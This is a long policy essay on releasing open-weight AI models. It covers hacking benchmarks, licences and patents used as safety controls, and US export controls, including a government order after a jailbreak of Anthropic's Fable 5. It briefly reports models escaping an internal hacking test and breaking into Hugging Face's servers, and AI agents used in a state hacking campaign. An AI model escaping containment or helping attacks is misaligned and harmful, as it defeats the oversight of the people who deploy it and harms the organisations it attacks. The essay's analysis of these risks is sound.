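ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks are based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The strongest closed models ran such code in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

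The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable closed models.

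These numbers have important limits. The testers ran only a few evaluations of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. They had also disabled the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the results suggest. The simulated network was deliberately built with a way in and had no defenders.

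Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models and ahead of earlier open ones. The testers could publish these results, but Moonshot still decided whether to release the weights.

Kimi K3 refused 94% of malicious hacking requests in Mistral's comparison, but its safeguards did not block the model's hacking attempts in the government tests. A model can apparently refuse most openly harmful requests and still carry out a hacking task.

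Other open models soon overtook Kimi K3 on some measures. Mistral published results from the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 41%, Mistral Large 4 scored 51%, and a new DeepSeek model scored 57%. The index is meant to measure defensive work, but attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws.

Open models still do much worse than closed ones on very long tasks. Amazon compared several models on a private set of such tasks. Ergo, the best open model tested, solved 20.5%, while Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. These were not hacking tests, but breaking into a well-defended network also requires a model to keep working towards a goal for hours.

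A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its running cost as well as its capability. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it many more times for the same money.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of leading models as autonomous agents. This is some evidence about the risk of accidents, but it is less relevant to deliberate misuse because a criminal can alter the model's behaviour anyway.

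### The case for publishing

Open weights can help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack. The incident also shows that a company can fail to contain what its model does even if it keeps the weights private.

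In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that defence needs to be cheap enough to use almost everywhere. A $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but a free model running on those devices might detect fraudulent emails and check activity logs for signs of an attack. Stout also thinks the company selling access to a model is usually best placed to stop abuse, and wants governments to press these companies for better security instead of banning open models.

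Researchers benefit too, because some safety work requires direct access to the weights. AISI itself has a team that does this kind of research.

Competition is another benefit, since free models limit what the leading companies can charge. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, warns that open models discourage companies from investing in better ones. Stout answers that the free operating system Linux did not stop investment in software and became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. Linux is a reasonable precedent for the economics, but it does not settle what to do about a model that can attack computer networks.

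Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies and governments. When the US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one way for countries to prepare for such withdrawals, because nobody else can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own machines.

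Poorer countries have fewer alternatives. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions (data centres that rent out computing power) in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offered the chips used for AI. Gomes worries that restrictions without good alternatives would push people towards unofficial tools and unsupervised foreign providers. He also points out that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. However, a company that offers such a service can monitor it or shut it down.

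### How much one more release adds

The decision to publish should depend on the marginal risk, which is the harm the release would add to what people could already do. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another may add very little. In the invented example, this might reduce the chance of a new $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The expected harm would fall to $50 million, and the company's $100 million gain would justify publication even without any public benefits.

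This is a good argument when an equal model is available on the same terms. A closed model is not available on the same terms, because its host can watch for misuse and block users. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for a state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Hosting the model allowed Anthropic to detect the campaign, though it did not prevent it.

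So the fair comparison for Kimi K3 was with GLM-5.2, not with the American models. Kimi K3 added some ability beyond GLM-5.2's, but the results do not measure how much harm that extra ability would cause.

The argument can also go wrong when companies use it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the starting point for judging the next one. Suppose ten companies publish in turn, and each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Every company can truthfully say it added only a little danger, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

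A company may also reason that a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. If so, its own release only makes the capability public earlier, but that still gives defenders less time to prepare.

### Why delay can be worth its cost

A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public, so it may be better to wait even when publication seems worthwhile on average.

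The version of the example with $600 million in public benefits shows why. Before counting the possible disaster, publication is worth $700 million to the company and the public together. Subtracting the expected harm of $500 million leaves $200 million. Suppose six months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model will cause the disaster, but the delay would reduce the $700 million to $550 million. The company would then publish only in the 99% of cases where the model proved safe. The expected value of waiting is 99% of $550 million, or about $545 million, far more than the $200 million from publishing immediately.

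Real tests are never this conclusive. If the company learned nothing in the six months and published anyway, the delay would waste $150 million. Waiting also achieves much less if another company releases an equal model in the meantime. The case for delay is therefore strongest when the model is clearly more dangerous than any open one, testers have a realistic chance of learning something, and rivals are likely to hold back too.

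Özcan and colleagues propose a system along these lines, in which developers would publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Mistral's three weeks of testing was a small step in this direction. But Mistral chose the length of the test and kept the right to publish the weights whatever the testers found, and a less patient owner could have skipped the testing.

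## Private licences, patents and promises used as safety controls

Owners of a dangerous technology can use their rights to contain it without waiting for a legislature. Owners tried this with nuclear physics and gene editing before AI companies adopted the idea.

### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently left Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough amount of it could sustain a reaction. He began filing British patent applications in March 1934. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he did not want the patent to become public because he believed a chain reaction could cause violent explosions.

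The Patent Office would ordinarily have published the patent, but section 30 of the *Patents and Designs Act 1907* made an exception for improvements in weapons. The inventor could assign such an invention to the Secretary of State for War or to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. If the new holder certified that the invention should stay secret, the Patent Office had to keep the application in a sealed packet until the patent expired, then give the packet to the holder rather than release it to the public. The holder could end the secrecy at any time.

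Szilard still needed a government department willing to keep the patent secret. Coombes (1935), the War Office's Director of Artillery, wrote in October that his department saw no reason for secrecy, although Szilard had explained his ideas to its researchers in person. The Admiralty was more receptive, and Szilard assigned the patent to it without payment. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the Patent Office accepted the patent in March 1936 but did not publish it until September 1949.

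The secrecy therefore came from the state holding the patent, since a private company that bought it could not have issued the certificate. Szilard also gave up the power to lift the secrecy himself. When he raised the matter in 1949, Perrin (1949), an official in Britain's atomic energy division, replied that the government had no objection. British officials still consulted the US Atomic Energy Commission before advising the Admiralty to release the application.

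Wellerstein thinks the secrecy protected very little. Szilard did not know which element would work, and his patent described neither a bomb nor a practical reactor. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. A few weeks later he learned that German scientists had split uranium and cancelled the withdrawal. Wellerstein tells Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and mainly hoped to interest British officials in his idea.

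The patent also gave nobody the power to stop other scientists from publishing their discoveries. A patent can stop someone from building a device, but a British one had no force in France. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and proposed that physicists in England, France and America keep results about chain reactions private. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. In March Joliot's team announced in *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Enrico Fermi, who had reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, now saw no point in waiting, and his and Szilard's groups at Columbia University published in April.

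### Ethical licences for gene editing

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a tool for changing an organism's genes. It forbids certain uses in the licences it grants to companies.

*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of these licences. In 2014 the Broad gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use its patents in human medicine. Editas agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm, and not to alter animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people. In 2016 the agricultural company Monsanto agreed not to use CRISPR for gene drives, sterile seeds or commercial tobacco research. A gene drive passes an engineered gene to almost all offspring, which can spread it through a wild population.

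Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gives the Broad's reasons for its restrictions. Gene drives might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria but could also disrupt ecosystems. Seed companies could use sterile seeds to make farmers buy new seed every year. The Broad worked out some restrictions in detail. For example, licensees may not modify tobacco to make better cigarettes but may use the plant to manufacture other products.

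Guerrini and colleagues see several advantages in restricting a technology through patent licences rather than government rules. Only one patent owner has to agree, so a restriction can take effect while legislators are still debating. The owner often developed the technology and may be the first to see how people could misuse it. A licence can also fit the licensee's business, and a court can enforce it, unlike most professional guidelines.

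The Broad can also sue a company that uses its methods without a licence, because a patent binds even people who have never dealt with its owner. A licensee that makes a forbidden gene drive breaks its contract and may also infringe the patent, so it could lose its licence and owe damages or an agreed penalty.

But a patent applies only in the country that granted it. The Broad can make a licensee promise to follow its restrictions everywhere, but it cannot bind a foreign laboratory that has signed nothing and works where no patent exists. A patent also expires after about 20 years, after which a newcomer needs no licence and does not have to accept the restrictions. Guerrini and colleagues regard the expiry date as an advantage because it gives society time to agree on permanent rules. That reasoning suits an ethical question that people need time to settle better than a hazard that will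 be just as serious in 20 years.

Another difficulty is that different owners may set different terms. Buyers pay less for a restricted licence, so an owner with a large financial stake in its patents has a reason to leave out the restrictions. But the Broad Institute and the agricultural company Pioneer, which controlled other CRISPR patents, now offer a joint licence that keeps the Broad's bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products, according to the Broad's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*.

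Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved. This would in effect require disclosure across the whole field. It would work only if Esvelt learned of secret experiments in time, because a court order cannot recall an engineered animal that has escaped and bred.

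### Use restrictions in AI licences

AI companies cannot easily copy the Broad's method, because patents are unlikely to cover model weights. Some companies instead publish the weights with a licence that forbids harmful uses.

The best-known family of such terms is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), an idea from 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and reports that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had licences that restricted harmful uses and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

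The researchers also ran a website where developers could build their own licence from a list of 25 restrictions. Developers created 308 licences in 14 months. Bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware were among the most popular choices, so hacking was evidently a concern for many developers.

Meta's terms for its Llama models work similarly. Its acceptable-use policy forbids using the models to harass or threaten others, among other things. In 2024 the US government asked for comments on how open models might affect sensitive areas such as health care and criminal justice. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reports that Meta cited this policy in its response.

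### From a forbidden use to a remedy

Suppose a company publishes a model under a licence that forbids using it to write malware, and a criminal downloads the weights and does so anyway. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), the paper that set out the idea behind RAIL, notes that ending a hosted service can be easier than going to court, but the company can't cut off access to weights the criminal has already downloaded.

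The company may learn about the malware only after an attack, and must then connect it to its model and find the person who wrote it. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether users follow these licences as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a program uses a certain model, but is less good at detecting what the program uses it for. Hidden marks in a model's answers might help trace them, but the researchers do not think current methods are good enough.

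If the company does find the criminal, it can end the licence and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. The court cannot enforce an order against hidden copies. Damages may also be small, because contract law normally compensates the company only for its own losses. The company gave the model away for free, so most of the harm fell on the victims of the attack, who were not parties to the licence.

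Companies have shown little interest in enforcing their use restrictions in court. As of late 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* could find no model developer that had sought damages or a court order over them, though developers had suspended some accounts. The paper considers the image generator Stable Diffusion an ideal test case. Its licence forbids harassment and exploitation, but many people had used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. No developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney, acting on behalf of the public, did sue operators of websites that misused open models.

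Cost is a poor explanation for this, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. According to the paper, they may also doubt whether their licences would hold up in court.

### A licence without copyright

A copyright licence permits copying that would otherwise be illegal. If the user breaks its conditions, the permission can end, and the owner can sue for infringement. The owner can also sue a stranger who copies the work without accepting any terms. This is how open-source software licences bind people who have never had contact with the programmer.

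If copyright does not cover weights, as seems likely in the United States, nobody needs the company's permission to copy them. The company can still try to enforce the licence as an ordinary contract, but it must show that the user agreed to the terms. Making people accept the terms before they download the weights improves its chances, but does not help against people who get the weights from another user.

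Even a signed contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law. Some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect, but courts disagree about which contract claims are overridden. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than bans on training a competing model, but that both are doubtful. A ban on malware therefore has a reasonable chance of being enforced against someone who personally agreed to it, but very little chance against anyone else.

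### What happens to the terms as models spread

Many users probably never see the restrictions. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains of licence labels from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub, a code-sharing website. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL or Meta's Llama licence, the application kept that type of licence only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications built on it that had an identifiable licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. In most cases the new label was permissive, allowing almost any use.

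An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a licensing risk or a conflict between labels in 55.46% of the models it analysed. One example is a model based on Llama 3 that its developer had relabelled with Apache 2.0, a permissive licence.

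These studies measured labels, not whether developers complied with the licence terms. A developer who drops the Llama label may never do anything Meta forbids, and changing the label does not cancel a contract the developer has accepted. The 2026 study also covers mainly popular models whose developers disclosed their training data, and developers do this for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. But a missing label makes enforcement harder, because the next user can plausibly claim not to have known about the restriction.

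Jewitt and colleagues compare AI licences with older software licences that require people to share their own code. Applications kept those licences 39% of the time. Programmers have had decades to build tools that check for such licences, and similar tools could warn developers when they drop an AI restriction. These tools would help honest developers comply but would do little about a criminal who intends to break the rule.

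### Promises that bind the owner

All these licences restrict people other than the owner, who can usually relax them or stop using them. DeepSeek restricted harmful uses of its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and then back.

An owner that worries about its own future decisions can try to limit them. Suppose a company wants to promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous hacking model for five years. The simplest way is to say so in a published release policy. Breaking the policy can embarrass the company, and US consumer-protection law may penalise the company if it deceives its customers. But the company can normally change the policy by announcing a new one.

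A company could write a restriction on publication into its charter, the legal document that governs it. Directors must follow the charter, and shareholders can sue them if they do not. Or the company could sign a contract with an outside organisation, such as a university or a safety charity, not to publish without the organisation's consent. The organisation could then ask a court to block a release.

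A trust goes further by giving some of the owner's power to trustees, who must use it for a stated purpose. In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees would eventually choose most of the company's directors. However, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

New managers can abandon a policy immediately. A charter is harder to change because that normally takes a shareholder vote. The contract and the trust stay in force whoever runs the company, although managers can ask the outside organisation to release it from the contract.

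A sale can weaken these controls. Someone who buys all the company's shares can replace the directors and amend the charter, unless the charter gives another party a veto. The company's contracts usually continue. If the buyer takes only the weights, the seller's policy and charter do not bind the buyer, and the contract does so only if the buyer takes it over. The outside organisation could protect itself by requiring the company to make any buyer accept the same promise.

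A promise to keep model weights private is even harder to enforce when the company is insolvent. The people running a bankrupt company have to raise money for its creditors, and the weights may be its most valuable property. US bankruptcy law lets them reject many contracts that neither side has finished performing. The outside organisation that was promised secrecy can then claim damages, but it usually has to share what is left with other creditors, and it is unclear whether a court would still order the company to keep the weights private. The creditors would probably not want the weights published, since secret weights should sell for more. The greater danger is that the highest bidder is careless or malicious.

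Trustees are best placed to keep control of a model after the company goes bankrupt if they own the rights in the model and the company only has a licence to use it. Creditors normally cannot sell what the company does not own, although a court can undo some transfers that an insolvent company made for too little in return. If the trustees can only choose directors, they may lose most of their influence once the company is bankrupt.

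Even a well-designed trust moves the decision to the trustees, much as Szilard's assignment moved it to the Admiralty, and they may misjudge the danger or decide to allow publication. The company's engineers still need a copy of the weights to run the model, so a court may learn of a forbidden release only after it has happened.

It is much easier to promise openness than secrecy, because a promise of secrecy has to be kept every day. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, is expressly irrevocable, so an owner who publishes a model under it cannot later withdraw permission from people who follow its terms, and those people already have the file.

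### Making private terms compulsory

Governments can reduce this dependence on the owner by requiring the owner to use its private rights. A 2024 California law makes certain AI companies put hidden marks in generated content so that people can identify it. If a company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the marking feature. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

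The company still writes and enforces the contract, but it can no longer choose to ignore a violation. The law covers the labelling of AI content, not hacking. A similar duty for dangerous uses would be most useful with hosted models, where the company can also end access when it revokes a licence.

In 2024 a US government agency suggested that officials approve a model's licence before its developer publishes the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* favours laws that forbid harmful uses directly. Such laws would apply to people who never accepted a licence, whether or not anyone owns the weights.

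## Export controls on model weights and model access

Export licences come from the government, and owning a technology does not exempt anyone from needing one. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main American export rules for AI are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

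### From an item to a licence

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia first has to check whether the chips are subject to the regulations. Almost everything in the United States is, and so are some foreign-made goods. The regulations also cover software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

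The company then looks for the chips on a list that gives each type of item a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A company can usually export an item that is not on the list without a licence.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the strictest rules for chips apply to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. On November 19, 2026, BIS also began to require a licence for chip exports to Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the rule that made this change, exempts American-owned buyers if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

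The company must also consider how the buyer will use the chips, since some uses require a licence wherever the chips go. One such use is running a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.

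If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent and can bar a company from exporting.

Technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so the company would need no licence if the engineer had a green card, but it might need one for an engineer on a work visa.

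BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The government does not publish the letters, but often follows them with a public rule.

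### Entry 4E091

BIS first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips, created entry 4E091 to cover the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would take about 290 days to reach that number.

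The licence requirement was worldwide, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It would have applied to an owner sending its own weights to a foreign partner. It would also have added an export offence to the theft in case A if the employee took the weights abroad. It would not have helped in case B, because a distiller never receives the weights.

The 10^26 threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. It could miss a smaller model trained mainly to hack and cover a large model with no special hacking ability. But a company can count the operations before it finishes training, so it would at least know early whether the rule applied.

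The entry never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Entry 4E091 still stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. BIS formally deleted the entry on November 19, 2026.

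The list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. An American company can usually send its weights abroad without a licence, unless another entry covers them, the recipient or use is restricted, or BIS has told the company by letter that it needs one.

### How publication ends the control

The regulations do not apply to most published information and software. Section 734.7 treats material as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, which includes a file posted on an open website.

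Entry 4E091 also excluded published weights, so, like a property right, it left the decision about publication to the owner. A company with a very large model might have needed a licence to send the weights to one firm in Brazil, but it could have posted them online without one, and anyone, including that firm, could then have downloaded them. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox.

The exclusion is in BIS's own regulations, so BIS could probably narrow it without a new law from Congress. It already has exceptions for some encryption software and certain computer files for 3D-printing guns, which remain controlled after publication. An exception for weights would have to specify which models it covered, perhaps by their training or their results in hacking tests, and require developers to get a licence before posting the weights. It would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge,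 as earlier controls on encryption software did.

Export controls on model weights would be hard to combine with open release. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The essay adds that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. An American criminal could download the model legally, and one American with a copy could send it anywhere.

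In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the period before publication, when a single company has the weights and the government knows whom to contact. Another is computing power, since people cannot copy chips the way they copy weights.

BIS's November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent large numbers of American chips abroad. This could slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of an existing model a company can run. It would do much less to stop a single attack, which can cost very little to run and does not need hundreds of advanced chips.

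### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

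Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

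The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available.

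On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The government relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model again. Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under the full restriction.

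On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the first letter and the last. Fable became available again worldwide on July 1, while Mythos remained limited to approved partners.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, warn officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. The commitments were voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown that it could take the company's best models off the market.

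### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the US government on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion said the shutdown threatened its existence.

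MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argues it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. That Act exempts most export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to make a harder case, usually that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

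As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the order's legality. The government may argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide, because Legion can use Fable again. Courts do not always accept this argument when a defendant has voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct and could resume it. Legion could point to Lutnick's letter of June 26, in which he reserved the right to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed.

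### The dispute about the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help its safeguards should block. Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers found one, but people disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export order was a last resort, Rozenshtein reports. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the order was a response to a phone call. He said the government had assessed the risks of the model itself, according to S&P Global (2026).

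Anthropic's first statement described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later said that Fable had found several flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

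This is good evidence that the reported examples added little danger. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could check its work. The tests are less informative about what else the jailbreak might have done. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, so a broader jailbreak of Fable could have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic said no one had found a jailbreak that broad, although it expected someone eventually would.

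The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic added that government researchers at CAISI had found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If those researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to cut off every foreign user at once.

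Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the best case for acting quickly. If officials think foreigners can obtain a dangerous capability, they can suspend access first and settle the technical argument later. This has some appeal for hosted models, because the company can restore access if the fear proves wrong. But the Fable order took more than two weeks to undo, and the delay hurt customers. A government that acts before checking the evidence needs a fast way to correct mistakes.

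### The dispute about motive

Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon right. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

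Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September a divided appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in a separate case that national security concerns justified the exclusion.

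Neither case was about the Commerce Department's letter. The California ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it does not show why Lutnick acted. Other facts suggest a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the government soon also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. The government lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which fits Commerce's account. But a government that wanted to pressure the company might have done the same.

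Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications receive. Because of secrecy and the lack of a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had treated Anthropic like its competitors.

### Weights, answers and access

The government could try to control a hosted model's weights, its answers, or people's access to it. The law supports some of these controls much better than others.

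Weights fit the existing rules best, because giving a foreign person a copy of them probably counts as releasing technology. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable's customers, and it would have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from accessing the model they had built.

It is less clear whether export controls cover a model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled product, such as certain hacking tools. A rule based on this idea could require a company to block particular answers while leaving the rest of the service open. Just Security notes that the debate over weights has largely overlooked this question, even though a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can ask the model for help.

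The letter of June 12 went further and restricted access to the models as a whole. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the regulations allow this. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

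BIS had taken a similar position for years. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* traces it to 2004, when the agency decided that a foreign national does not receive a deemed export merely by operating a controlled item. BIS applied the same approach to cloud computing in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The Japanese company Timewell points out that, under the 2009 opinion, a provider of computing power does not have to ask its customers' nationality. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when the agency sent the letter to Anthropic.

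Commerce could argue that a chatbot differs from ordinary cloud software because foreign laboratories can distil it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering compiled software. A skilled person can sometimes recover something like the source code from a compiled program, but the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatbot access a deemed export if the possibility of reverse engineering does not have that effect for compiled software.

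### The two legal grounds

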